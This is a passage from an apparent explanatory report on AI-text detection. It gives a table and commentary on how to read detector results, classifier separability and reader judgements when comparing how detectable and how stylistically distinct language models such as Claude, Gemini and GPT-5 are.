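| Detectors disagree about which model is easier to catch | The ranking depends on the detector and is a poor guide to style |
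| Detection rates are equal, but a classifier can tell the models apart | The models are equally detectable but write differently |
| Detection rates are equal, the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is no higher than the baseline, and readers can't sort the texts | The models write very much alike in this genre |

Originality.ai's gap between Claude and Gemini in the Chicago study is an example of the first result, and GPT-5's low detection rate in the PNAS experiment is an example of the second. Muse-Glimmer partly fits the third, but Nakajima and Mizuno didn't ask readers to guess which abstracts were human.

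If a classifier easily separates two models but experienced readers can't, the difference is real but probably too slight or scattered to matter to an editor. If readers can separate them but the classifier can't, the classifier is too weak or had too few examples, and its detection rates shouldn't count as evidence that the models write alike.
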